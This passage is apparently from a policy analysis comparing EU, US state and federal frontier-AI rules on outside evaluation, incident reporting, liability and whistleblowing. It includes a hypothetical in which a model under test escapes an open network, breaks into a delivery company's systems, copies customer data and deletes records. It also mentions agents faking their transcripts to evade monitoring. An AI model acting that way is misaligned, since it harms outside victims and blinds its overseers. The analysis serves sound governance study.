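| EU AI Act: duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Only if the Commission steps in | The Commission and its experts can demand it, including source code | The Commission | No duty to publish the evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
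| EU Code of Practice: July 2025 | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | "Appropriate" | The EU's AI Office, through the developer | A summary, where it helps to reduce risk | None of its own |
| California SB 53: January 2026 | No | No rule | No audit report | How far outsiders took part | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: January 2027 | No | No rule | No audit report | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
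| Illinois SB 315: January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | "Materials" the auditor reasonably needs | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal FRONTIER Act: only proposed | Yes, every year, with continuing assessment of the largest developers | Records, staff and systems | The developer; for the largest, also the Commerce Department | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
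| White House accord: 29 September 2026 | Signatories promise it | Unspecified | A committee of the board | No promise | None |

The penalties go to the authorities. The law is less settled on whether a company harmed by a model can recover its losses.

### The EU's binding Act and voluntary Code

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The article does not specify who must run the tests, so a developer could in principle run them all itself.

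The Code of Practice gives more detail on what the Act requires. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse must still comply and show this some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, signatories test a model for systemic risks themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

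The exception for a failed search is sensible because there are so few evaluators, but it could reward a developer that offers terms no evaluator wants to accept. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to check what the developer offered as well as how long it searched. It will know which cases to check, because a signatory that used no outside evaluator has to justify this in its report to the office.

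The Code doesn't define the "appropriate" access that evaluators should get, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also run its own evaluation when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means. Refusing can lead to a fine of up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, several hundred times what California could impose for a single violation.

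This is the strongest right of access in any of these regimes, because the evaluator doesn't need an invitation from the developer. But the Commission has to decide to use it, and by then the model will often already be on sale.

### Disclosing an evaluator and submitting to an audit

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the report must describe the role third parties played in assessing catastrophic risks, and that a developer can include this information in its system card.

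This is only a duty to disclose. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and one that gave a firm two days with the model can report that an outside firm took part. The disclosure is still useful because a customer can compare developers and ask why one used no outside evaluators.

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include this requirement.

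New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires only disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the Illinois law's biggest difference from the other two.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

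Illinois's AI safety act limits the audit to the developer's internal controls and its compliance with one section of the Act, on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor could find that a developer had complied without checking whether it had reported every incident to the state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations.

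A compliance audit also uses the developer's own framework as its standard. If the framework commits the company to testing for cyberattacks once a year with its own staff, and the company does so, it passes. Someone else would have to judge whether one internal test a year is enough.

Illinois law entitles the auditor to all "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking. These are fair precautions against leaks, but an auditor without full notes will find it hard to defend its conclusions later.

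The state has no clear right to see everything the auditor wrote. The developer sends a redacted copy of the auditor's report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the redactions stay even when they ask for access. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, but the officials who enforce the law may have to trust that explanation without seeing the redacted text.

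Illinois bars an evaluator and the developer it evaluates from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is unclear whether a large consulting partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CNBC describes one as a framework for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI companies against safety criteria, and the other as a state registry of AI auditors. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, though particular duties can start later. As CNBC describes them, neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. A registry helps buyers identify auditors, but it does little to make auditors independent if the developer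 still chooses which one to hire. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using independent verification organisations.

### The proposed federal law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would go much further than any state has, but it isn't law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September.

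The bill has three levels of outside scrutiny. Any frontier developer would have to disclose how far third parties took part in assessing a model. Large developers would also need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois, but the auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment.

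Unlike a compliance auditor, that organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, it would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any material limit on access. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and if officials thought the redactions were excessive, a senior official at the Commerce Department could read the original and decide.

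These rules would fix several faults in current practice. They would also cover subcontractors, who would take on the verifier's duties for their part of the work while the verifier stayed responsible for all of it. But the rules would apply only to a verifier's official assessments, so they would not cover a firm that a developer hired for ordinary cyber tests, as several developers hired Irregular.

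The weakest part is the standard, which counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with any precision, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, which might encourage it to be strict or might discourage good organisations from applying.

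Even if the bill passed quickly, it would take time to have an effect. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the government would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" would exempt existing laws. As drafted, the ban has no delayed start, while the federal duty to hire an auditor begins a year after enactment. Illinois could therefore lose its audit rule before the federal one replaced it. Congress could avoid this by starting both on the same day.

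An earlier discussion draft from June raised a similar problem, because its language could override the three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). OpenAI has told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it supports the provision on verifiers, CNBC reports.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page statement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It sets out four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording:

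1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

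The promise about the board is the most useful, because a committee that receives evaluators' findings directly would be harder to keep uninformed. A director who has read a warning will also find it harder to claim later that nobody told the board.

The promise about external auditors is much vaguer. A company could keep it by hiring a friendly consultancy for a week. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also has no start date and no promise to publish anything. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, so they will write the first version of the rules that apply to them.

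Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. It is neither a statute nor a regulation, and it gives no official the power to inspect or fine anyone. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might face a case under ordinary trade law for deceiving consumers. A company that did nothing and made no such claim would be much safer. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

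### One contractor's fault under each set of rules

Suppose a contractor is testing an unreleased model for a large developer in early 2027. Somebody leaves the test network open, as happened at Irregular. The model breaks into a delivery company's systems, copies its customers' details and deletes records. This causes $2 million in damage but no injuries. The contractor notices on Monday 22 February and tells the developer on Monday 1 March.

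| Rule | Must the developer report? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if the developer signed it | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 6 March |
| EU AI Act, if it didn't sign | Yes, if the damage counts as a serious incident | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California | No, unless someone is hurt | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March |
| New York | Probably the same as in California | The state's AI oversight office | 4 March |
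| Illinois | No, unless someone is hurt | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 4 March |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Yes, if the break-in counts as loss of control | Commerce Department | 4 March |
| White House accord | Only within the company | Board committee | No deadline |

The reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois apply only if the incident meets each state's definition, and this one probably doesn't. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control as an example of what a developer must report within 15 days. But under California's statute, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Illinois uses the same test with a 72-hour deadline.

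A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the term covers only death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The $1 billion threshold is 500 times the delivery company's loss.

A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the test wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour. Agents that fake their own transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face case, might meet that definition, but a model that openly attacks the wrong company would not. On this reading, the developers in the Irregular case probably faced no California reporting deadline, which helps explain why they disclosed at different speeds.

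The FRONTIER Act doesn't require an injury, so it would cover many more incidents than laws that do. But it doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that its model followed its instructions and only the network was wrong. A short definition that includes unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would resolve this.

The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer might argue that they don't cover an unreleased version. But signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, which suggests that unreleased versions are covered, so a cautious developer would report.

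Every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the problem. The contractor breaks none of these rules by staying silent for a week, because none of them requires a contractor of this kind to report anything. A developer can require notice within 24 hours in the contract, but a law could achieve the same by starting the deadline period when anyone working for the developer learns of the problem.

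None of the reports goes to the delivery company either. American data-breach laws generally require the business that owns personal data to notify its customers, but the delivery company can't do that until somebody tells it about the break-in. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, suggests that companies ask their AI and testing suppliers to notify them of incidents that start in a supplier's environment and spread to their own. That would help a company with such a supplier, but the delivery company may never have heard of the contractor.

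### Who pays for the damage

The delivery company would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law. It would argue that the contractor should have closed the network, that the developer should have checked, and that both could foresee what a model with its safeguards switched off might do. The developer and contractor may have agreed which of them pays, but that agreement would not bind the delivery company. How a court would divide the blame is unsettled, and such cases may well end in private settlements that leave the question open.

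The newer AI laws give victims little help. The Illinois General Assembly expressly ruled out private lawsuits under its Act. Europe's new product liability rules apply to products sold from December 2026 and treat software as a product. They compensate only individuals, so a company seeking compensation would have to rely on national law.

Computer-misuse law fits this case badly because it was written for people who mean to break in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The contractor intended the model to attack a simulated machine, and the model isn't a legal person whose intentions a court could judge. Victims can sue under the same law if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, but they must show a violation. The law also excludes claims for negligently designed software. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act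 similarly requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the contractor saw on 22 February that the model was inside a real company's systems and let it continue. This gives companies a reason not to read their logs, since they can then more easily claim ignorance. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove. A clear duty to monitor tests would remove this incentive.

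The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers unusual protection from lawsuits. Nobody could sue them over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity covers catastrophic risks, so a victim could probably still sue a careless verifier over a $2 million break-in, even though the Act would bar a suit over the same carelessness in a billion-dollar catastrophe.

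There is a decent argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability, because a small nonprofit couldn't survive one large claim and might refuse the work. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would address this and still leave verifiers with something to lose if they were careless.

### Protection for people who report problems

The state laws protect some employees of developers. SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's labour code. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for the California Legislature, describes them as enhanced protection for employees who report safety violations. Illinois covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address it. Large developers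 must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with directors every quarter.

The list of people these employees may tell does not include outside evaluators. This section would not cover an Illinois employee who described a broken monitor to METR, even if METR were working inside the company at the time. This gap matters after OpenAI's October dismissals, whatever the truth about them. Lawmakers could add any evaluator the developer has formally engaged, which would protect useful conversations without letting staff send secrets to anyone.

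The evaluators' staff have less protection, because the rules on the developer's employees don't apply to them. Illinois lets members of the public, including evaluators, report a critical safety incident, but the Act doesn't stop the developer from ending the evaluator's contract afterwards. The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a subtitle that included whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, though it would let a licensed verifier refer violations to the attorney general.

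EU law protects whistleblowers better. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees and people who work for contractors and subcontractors, and it counts the early cancellation of a supplier's contract as possible retaliation.

Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Contracts for testing before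 release could adopt the same limit.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the federal computer fraud law. The policy covers only research designed to avoid harm, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. An evaluator whose model unexpectedly accesses someone else's network might be covered if the evaluator had taken proper care to isolate the test, but that would depend on a prosecutor's judgement.
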